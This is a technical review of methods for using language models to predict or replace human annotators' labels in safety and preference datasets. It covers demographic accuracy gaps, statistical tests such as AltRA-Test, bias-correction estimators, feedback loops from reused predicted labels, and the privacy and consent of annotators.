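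On DICES, which has no human guesses to compare with, all 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the training data having less evidence about such groups. However, small groups also have few raters, so their "true" average is noisy, which raises the measured error even for a perfect model. Noise is unlikely to explain why GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, had larger errors for Black raters than for White raters, because DICES-350 has about 30 of each. For several models, errors fell as the group narrowed from Generation Z to less educated Generation Z men, so a narrower group isn't always harder to predict.

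### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

In the toxicity test, reasoning step by step before answering often made the models' estimates worse, although it might be expected to bring in more points of view. Amin and colleagues read some of this reasoning and found that it tended to shift from estimating how many people would object to assessing whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

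In one case, a comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of non-binary annotators would find it toxic, and its stated reasoning was that they were not the target. The actual figure was 89%, apparently because the annotators reacted to the hostile tone regardless of the target.

Reasoning tended to lower the models' estimates, which helped those that had started too high. Non-binary annotators found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's average estimate was 79%, so reasoning made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano started at 61% and 59%, so reasoning made them less accurate. Comparing both settings on some real labels would therefore help a builder choose between them.

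### The spread of labels

A perfect estimate of the average label determines the spread only when there are two possible labels. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of using a model to estimate the spread of yes-or-no labels for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They either asked the model what percentage of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. In 95% of 120 comparisons, asking for a percentage better predicted which items people disagreed about. Counting the most likely labels was usually better for predicting the majority label. One would expect these results if asking for the most likely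 label removes disagreement, since a model that assigns high confidence to "safe" being the most likely label should give that answer all ten times, whether 60% or 95% of people agree.

The models predicted poorly on the most contested items, where between a third and half of the annotators were in the minority. Always predicting an even split would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points there, but the models' predicted percentages were wrong by 19 to 29 points when averaged over model sizes, depending on the dataset and prompt.

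The effect of reasoning depended on how the model had learned to reason. Ordinary chat models usually did better on contested items when the prompt asked them to think step by step. Models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, for example in mathematics, outperformed comparable chat models on these items in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 cases, Ni and colleagues found that the reward-trained models' reasoning mostly focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way. This resembles the drift that Amin and colleagues describe, although the models in the 2025 study are now old.

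Using several different models as panel members may not restore the spread of human labels. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models disagree with one another less than people do on safety tasks. In their own test, pairs drawn from five models gave different labels to 10% to 20% of chatbot responses about drugs and weapons.

Models that share training data and methods may also make the same mistakes. The formula for the average shows how much this matters. If the errors of k judges have a correlation of γ, the panel reduces variance only as much as this number of independent judges would:

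effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, for example, ten judges provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above two. In the toxicity test, mixing models from different companies reduced the error modestly, but the mixture was often still less accurate than the best single model.

Model judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to human opinion. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models compare answers written by models from the same four families. No model judged its own answers, but each family favoured answers from its own models. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. It was largest for Gemma, whose judges gave Gemma's answers 54.3% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 45.9%.

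Changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a balanced panel. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. The judges were older models, and newer ones may be more stable. Still, a three-to-one split among such judges doesn't show that people would split the same way. Awuni and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that correlated errors make a panel of judges less diverse than it looks, but they don't measure this themselves.

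### AltRA-Test: replacing one human label

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduce a statistical test of whether a model can take the place of one human annotator. Earlier tests of this kind require the same people to label every item. AltRA-Test needs only three or more human labels per item, and it doesn't use annotator IDs. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
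2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate the agreement among them, R_h.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's label and calculate the agreement again, R_m.
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
5. Repeat these steps 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The last term in step 4 is the loss of agreement the test tolerates, which is larger when people agree less. If human agreement is 0.20, as in DICES-350, the tolerated loss is 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08. The model must therefore keep agreement above 0.12, with some room for sampling error.

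The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 combinations of model and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of the 201 cases. With the best prompt for each case, they passed in 95, or 47%. The 47% is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass.

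Success depended mainly on the dataset. The table shows agreement under the standard prompt on five text datasets. A model label that raises agreement is closer to the other annotators' labels than a typical human label is.

| Dataset | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 (chatbot safety) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| EPIC (irony) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
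| MultiPref (preferences between answers) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Persuasion (persuasiveness) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Scruples (moral verdicts) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The much smaller Gemma model does best on DICES and worst on Scruples, so a model that suits one task may be a poor choice for another. No model passed on Persuasion. The researchers found that about 100 items are often enough for the test, so a builder can practically run it for each new task.

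A model that labels at random can pass the test when human agreement is very low. In simulations, such a model passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05, 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets have an agreement of 0.12 or less, so passing on these is weak evidence that a model understands the task.

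### Passing for the pool but not for every group

A model can pass AltRA-Test by agreeing with the largest group of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

The researchers therefore ran the test separately for 13 groups of DICES-350 raters, defined by age, education, gender or race. With their best prompts, four models passed on the pooled ratings: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups.

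These failures were narrow, and a model is more likely to fail at least one test when there are 13. Latinx raters also had the highest agreement of any group, 0.25, which makes it harder to replace one of them with an outsider without lowering agreement. The result is a good reason to check Latinx raters' judgments separately, but it doesn't show that Gemma represents every group well. Human agreement was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, and it was 0.14 among White raters.

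The test also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the DICES researchers had removed for poor work. Careless raters lower human agreement, so they may have made the test easier to pass. Repeating the test with the other 104 would show whether they did.

### When higher agreement counts as failure

AltRA-Test has no upper limit on agreement. This makes sense if the builder wants one good label per item, because a model that agrees with people more than they agree with one another is probably capturing their shared judgment with less noise. But such a model is a problem if the builder wants to preserve disagreement.

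Suppose 70% of annotators call half of the conversations "safe", and 70% call the other half "unsafe". Two randomly chosen people give the same label with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, where chance would give 0.5. Agreement is therefore

(0.58 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.16

If a model that always gives the majority label replaces one of three people, it matches each of the other two with probability 0.7. The average over the three pairs is then (0.58 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.66, and agreement doubles to 0.32. If the model replaced all three people, agreement would be 1. This model would do very well on AltRA-Test, even though it would never give the minority label.

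Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence version of the test for builders who want to preserve disagreement. A model passes only if it neither raises nor lowers agreement by as much as the margin. In the example, the standard margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.084. The model raises agreement by 0.16, so it fails.

The choice of test can change whether a model passes on real data. On a dataset of restaurant reviews with star ratings, human agreement was 0.72, and every model raised it to between 0.77 and 0.79. All of them passed the standard test. The equivalence version would allow a rise of only about 0.035, even with the researchers' slightly wider margin, so all of them would probably fail. A builder who wants the number of stars a review implies would welcome the rise in agreement, but it would be unwelcome to someone studying how differently people read the same review.

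The researchers have tried the equivalence version only in simulations, where it needed many more items than the standard test. A simulated model that was exactly as noisy as the people should pass, but it passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Failing this version is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from people, especially in a small dataset.

### Finding the right dissenters

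Even the equivalence version doesn't test whether a model can predict who dissents. In the example with 70% majorities, suppose the model draws its label for each conversation at random from the real split. It then matches each person with probability 0.58, just as another person would, so agreement stays at 0.16. With enough items, the model would pass both versions of the test without any information about individuals.

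AltRA-Test also replaces only one human label in three, so it can't show what happens when the whole panel is simulated. Omar and colleagues leave a test of the model's whole distribution of labels to future work. They also warn against choosing a panel just because its labels are diverse, since the diversity may reflect noise rather than a minority view.

Information about individual annotators can also improve the predicted spread of labels. In Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, annotator IDs improved the predicted distribution of ratings on contested texts, and the leading teams in LeWiDi-2025 built their soft labels from individual predictions. But a better distribution doesn't guarantee that a model correctly predicts who dissents, and PersonaJudge predicted only a little over a third of deviation items correctly.

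A builder who has some real labels from the same annotators can test whether the right simulated annotators dissent by shuffling each item's simulated labels among them, similar to a control He and colleagues used. Shuffling leaves the item's average and spread unchanged, so any fall in individual accuracy must come from losing the link between labels and people. In the opening example, shuffling would reduce accuracy from 100% to about 58% for the model that can tell the annotators apart, but leave it at about 58% for the random draws.

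If accuracy falls when labels are shuffled among annotators, the model may only have learned who is strict. To test whether it has learned more, the builder can shuffle labels only among annotators who call about the same share of items unsafe. If accuracy still falls, the model has learned something about which items each person objects to.

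## Using predicted labels in preference and safety datasets

A dataset builder whose model has passed these tests still has to decide which people to recruit, how many labels to collect from each, which items to leave to humans, whether to publish predicted labels separately, and how to combine them. The early decisions limit the later ones, because nobody can check or correct predictions for people who supplied no labels.

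### Which people to recruit

Active learning saves labels by training a model on a few of them, using it to choose the next items for people to label, and repeating the process. Most versions choose only the items, but van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, also choose the annotator. They compare random choice with three rules:

- **Label minority** picks the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
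- **Semantic diversity** picks the annotator whose earlier items differ most in content from the new one.
- **Representation diversity** picks the annotator whose past items and labels least resemble those of the others available.

The researchers simulated the process on existing datasets by revealing one label at a time. The table shows F1 scores on DICES-990, where each conversation has about 73 ratings. The last column gives the average score for the lowest-scoring tenth of raters. Semantic diversity has two results because the researchers tested it with two ways of choosing conversations.

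| Choice of rater | Labels saved | F1, majority label | F1, average rater | F1, worst-off raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all labels used) | – | 59.0 | 37.1 | 12.3 |
| Random | 37% | 53.2 | 43.2 | 16.7 |
| Label minority | 33% | 55.5 | 42.4 | 15.5 |
| Semantic diversity | 36%, 38% | 61.0, 63.1 | 44.2, 43.9 | 16.4, 18.4 |
| Representation diversity | 30% | 58.9 | 43.1 | 16.9 |

Choosing at random gives most of the benefit for individual raters. Chance also affects the results, since the two semantic diversity runs differ by two points in their scores for the worst-off raters. Both runs should have labelled the same conversations, because each round was large enough to include the whole training set. The savings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers measured them at the round that scored best on validation data, which someone building a dataset could identify only after paying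 for later rounds.

On two other datasets, with three or four labels per item, choosing the annotator made little difference because there were few to choose from.

Seeking out unusual annotators can also exaggerate disagreement. By the end of collection, the spread of labels was close to the real one for 64% of conversations when annotators were chosen at random, but for only 17% when they were chosen by representation diversity. Dataset builders who favour some annotators should still choose partly at random, record each person's chance of selection, and give more weight to labels that were less likely to be collected.

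*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) uses a model with one head per annotator to choose which texts to label and which annotator should label each one. Trained on about 30% of the labels, the model reached an F1 of 52.3 on majority labels, compared with 55.8 when trained on all of them. On the Gab Hate Corpus, however, models trained on labels chosen by its selection methods predicted majority labels about as well as models trained on randomly chosen labels. The approach also requires the same annotators to remain available throughout the project.

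### How many labels to collect

To estimate an average, a builder needs many people. If K people each label the same N items, the variance of the average rating is

σ_a²/N + σ_b²/K + (σ_c² + σ_e²)/(NK)

where the four variances are those of items, strictness, interactions and residual noise. More items don't reduce the second term. If people's rates of answering "unsafe" have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, strictness alone gives a panel of five a standard error of 8.9 points, however many conversations they label. With 40 people it is 3.2 points.

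In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show that ignoring this can lead evaluators to collect too few labels. They tested how many labels it takes to tell a perfect model from a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered. On toxicity data, 500 labels seemed enough when they scored accuracy and treated every rating as independent, but it took 2,500 when they accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments.

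On DICES, comparing the models' label shares with the raters' took only 1,000 labels, and the best split was 100 raters for each of ten conversations. Ten conversations were enough because the altered model is equally wrong on every conversation. A real model might fail only on medical questions, and a sample of ten conversations could easily include none.

Extra labels for one item soon become less useful. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted one annotator's emotion label from other people's labels for the same item. On three datasets, the second extra label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

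Predicting individuals' labels requires more labels from each person. For a prompted model, a reasonable plan might be 100 labels each: 30 as examples, 50 for testing, and 20 repeats to estimate the self-consistency ceiling. Twenty people would provide 400 repeats in total. Everyone should label the same test items so that the builder can find deviation items.

### Which items to leave to humans

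People should label the items on which the model is least reliable, but the model's predictions may not identify them. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion. It found a moderate correlation between predicted and real disagreement, but its models often underestimated disagreement on the items where people took opposite sides. A dataset builder who sends people only the items a model predicts will be contested will miss some of the most divisive ones.

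Part of the human annotation budget should therefore go to randomly chosen items. The human labels on these items can also be used to check the model with AltRA-Test before it replaces any annotators, and to correct averages computed from its predictions.

Repeated human labels can also improve the choice of items. Ni and colleagues found that small models trained on many human labels predicted disagreement better than the best large language models on all their emotion data. On hate speech and preference data, each approach did better on one of two subsets.

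### Publishing and combining labels

A published dataset should mark every label as human or predicted. For predicted labels, it should also give the probability, the model version and the information the model had about the annotator. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human and AI preference labels as separate sources and defines bias as the difference between their preference probabilities. If a dataset combines the two without marking them, later users can't estimate that bias.

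Keeping individual labels also preserves how much annotators agreed on a preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. A model trained on the combined preference learns to be direct with everyone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing each annotator's preferences, cites evidence that training on combined labels rewards a model for a decisive choice as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

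When users need a single figure, the builder can use real labels where they exist and predicted probabilities elsewhere, then weight people to match the population the dataset is meant to represent. Suppose older people make up 20% of the panel but 40% of a chatbot's users, and they call 50% of replies unsafe, while everyone else calls 20% unsafe. The unweighted average is 26% and the weighted average is 32%. The dataset's documentation should state which population the builder chose, because that choice determines whose judgment counts.

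### Correcting an average with a human sample

A random sample of human labels can correct a biased average. Suppose a model calls 30% of all items unsafe. On a random sample, it calls 28% unsafe and people call 36% unsafe, so it is 8 points too low there. The corrected estimate is

30% + (36% − 28%) = 38%

In general,

estimate = (average prediction over all items) + (average of human label − prediction over the sample)

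The estimate is higher than the 36% from human labels alone because the model labels a slightly smaller share of items unsafe in the sample than in the whole dataset. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The precision depends on how often the model's label for an item differs from a person's. Suppose the sample has 400 items with one human label each, and the full dataset is very large.

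| Items on which model and human disagree | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points |
| No model used | 2.4 points |

With 20% disagreement, the model adds little precision. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a weight λ, so the estimate becomes 36% + λ(30% − 28%). The best λ here is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 37.2% with a standard error of 2.0 points. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions can also help, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports for regressions that combine human and model labels.

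The correction applies only to the average. In a dataset of 10,000 items, it suggests that people would call about 3,800 unsafe rather than 3,000, but it doesn't identify the additional 800 or show who would object to them.

### When ratings are missing unevenly

The simple correction fails if people skip some items more often than others. Suppose a builder asks for ratings of 100 mild and 100 severe conversations. People rate all the mild ones but only 50 of the severe ones. They consider 20% of mild and 60% of severe conversations unsafe, so the true average is 40%. The model predicts 15% and 40%, an average of 27.5%.

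The model's predictions are 5 points too low on mild conversations and 20 points too low on severe ones. The error averages 10 points over the 150 completed ratings, so the simple correction gives 37.5%. Counting each completed severe rating twice raises the average error to 12.5 points and gives the correct 40%.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a general version of this method:

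estimate = (average of μ over the target population) + (average of α × (human rating − μ) over the ratings requested)

Here μ is a model's prediction of the human rating from the rater's traits, the text and a "persona rating", which a language model gives when asked to answer as that rater. The weight α is larger for kinds of raters and texts that are underrepresented among the completed ratings, and zero for missing ratings. The method is doubly robust, meaning it works if either μ or α is accurate enough. In the example, a model that correctly predicted 20% and 60% would have an average error of zero, so the weights wouldn't matter.

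The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on modified versions of PRISM and DICES. They varied how many ratings were missing, how far the raters and texts differed from the target population, and how good the persona ratings were. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should happen about 95% of the time. RePPI is a version of prediction-powered inference that first learns to predict human ratings from the model's ratings.

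| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

DICES is the more realistic test because it has 25 human ratings for each of 300 conversations, while GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in the PRISM test. On DICES, the doubly robust intervals were nearly twice as wide as RePPI's but still contained the true average less often than they should.

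The method assumes that the recorded traits and text explain why the available ratings differ from the target population's. If the people most upset by a conversation stop rating, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes them from those who continue, neither μ nor α can correct the result.

### Valid estimates for each group

A correction for the whole population can leave a large error for one group. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, therefore estimate a separate average for each group and collect more human labels where the language model seems least accurate. Their method has four steps:

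1. A language model rates every text.
2. The researchers collect some human labels at random and train a second model to predict the squared error of those ratings from annotators' demographics.
3. They collect more labels from people for whom the predicted error is high, updating the error model after each batch.
4. They correct each group's average, dividing each observed error by that label's chance of selection so that heavily sampled people don't count too much.

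They tested this on 1,000 politeness and 1,000 offensiveness ratings, with a budget of 200 human labels per task and 20 trials. The table shows the average error for offensiveness, in percentage points, when using GPT-5.2.

| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a demographic persona | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with example ratings | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
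| Correction with random human labels | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction with targeted human labels | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the correction itself. Targeting reduced the error for people aged 50 and over by only 0.4 points and raised it by 4.9 points for the youngest group. On politeness, targeting helped the oldest group more, lowering the error from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but again raised the average error. With both kinds of correction, the confidence intervals for offensiveness contained the true group average in 95% of trials, averaged over the three age groups, compared with 13% for the persona intervals.

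Targeting doesn't guarantee more labels from small groups. In the offensiveness task, the average number from Black annotators fell from 9.0 to 6.8. A builder who must report on a small group should therefore set a minimum number of labels for it. The method also collects extra labels from groups whose members disagree a lot, because it can't distinguish their disagreement from the model's bias.

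Like the doubly robust method, this method corrects averages but not individual labels. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that a finding about people over 50 is not a claim about how any particular person over 50 thinks.

### When predicted labels train the next model

Suppose an annotator disagrees with the majority on 30 of 100 items, and a model correctly predicts ten of these disagreements and no others. If a builder stores the predictions as real labels, the other 20 disagreements are recorded as agreement, and the annotator's disagreement rate drops from 30% to 10%. If a second model is trained on these labels and also predicts only a third of the disagreements in them, the rate falls to about 3%. A model that predicts too much disagreement, as PersonaJudge does, would instead add disagreements the annotator never had.

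Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse this kind of reuse. In each round, m new human labels and k model labels join the training data. If each model's predictions differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure, such as the share labelled "unsafe", the total drift never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ

If each round adds 200 human labels and 800 model labels, and δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 points. If no new human labels are added, the formula gives no limit. Always choosing the most likely label can make δ large. Drawing labels at random from accurate probabilities keeps δ small, but may still attribute dissenting labels to the wrong annotators.

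Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) made the closest measurement for individual labels in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*. They filled in the labels that annotators had not given in six datasets. One of their methods, based on recommender systems, reduced the variance of the labels in all six. They also trained new models on the completed data and tested them on real labels.

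Predicted labels can lose dissent with little change in the overall score. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the overall score for individual labels hardly changed, but F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.654 on posts with high disagreement and rose from 0.965 to 0.968 on posts with low disagreement.

The researchers prompted ChatGPT to predict labels for the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset. On five of the six datasets, 30 predicted labels worked better as examples than an annotator's few real ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they tested one label per person and reported the best prompt for each condition. Kanclerz, Bielaniewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Model-Based Data Acquisition for Subjective Multi-Task NLP Problems*, also found that training only on predicted labels helped their system choose what to annotate on some datasets.

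The 2023 imputation study covers only one round of reuse, with models that are now old. No published study seems to have followed individual annotators' dissent over several rounds. The nearest evidence is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which found that repeated training on generated text widened demographic gaps before the usual measures of model quality got worse. Builders should therefore keep a test set labeled only by humans and check deviation items after every round.

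### Privacy, consent and speaking for others

Someone who agrees to label 100 conversations hasn't necessarily agreed to let a model predict their labels for 10,000 more. Lowmanstone and colleagues warn that predicting individuals' labels may reproduce parts of their identity, misuse their data or violate a right to be forgotten, and they urge developers to get consent first. For that consent to be meaningful, developers should explain what the model will predict and who will see the results. If an annotator withdraws, developers should delete both the real and the predicted labels, and may need to retrain any model that used them.

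Removing names does little to protect annotators from being identified when a dataset includes detailed profiles. In the toxicity data that Fleisig and colleagues used, for example, most full profiles matched only one annotator. Publishing broader age bands, or keeping profiles separate from labels, reduces this risk but makes the data less useful for prediction.

Targeted recruitment may also require members of marginalised groups to read more offensive material, because models often predict these groups' labels least accurately. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend telling these annotators about this and paying them accordingly.

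Consent is harder to obtain when a model's predictions are used to represent people who never took part. No one can ask "Black women over 50" as a group for permission, and its members can't correct a prediction they never see. Lowmanstone and colleagues point out that cheap simulated opinions may also discourage developers from asking real people.

Leaving people out also has a drawback. If three annotators label a conversation and none belongs to the group it insults, the majority label still affects how a chatbot treats that group. If a model predicts that members of the group would object, the dataset's builder could ask some of them. This is a good reason to use predictions to find missing views and decide whom to recruit, but a weaker reason to publish the predictions as those people's opinions, especially when the model knows only their demographics.
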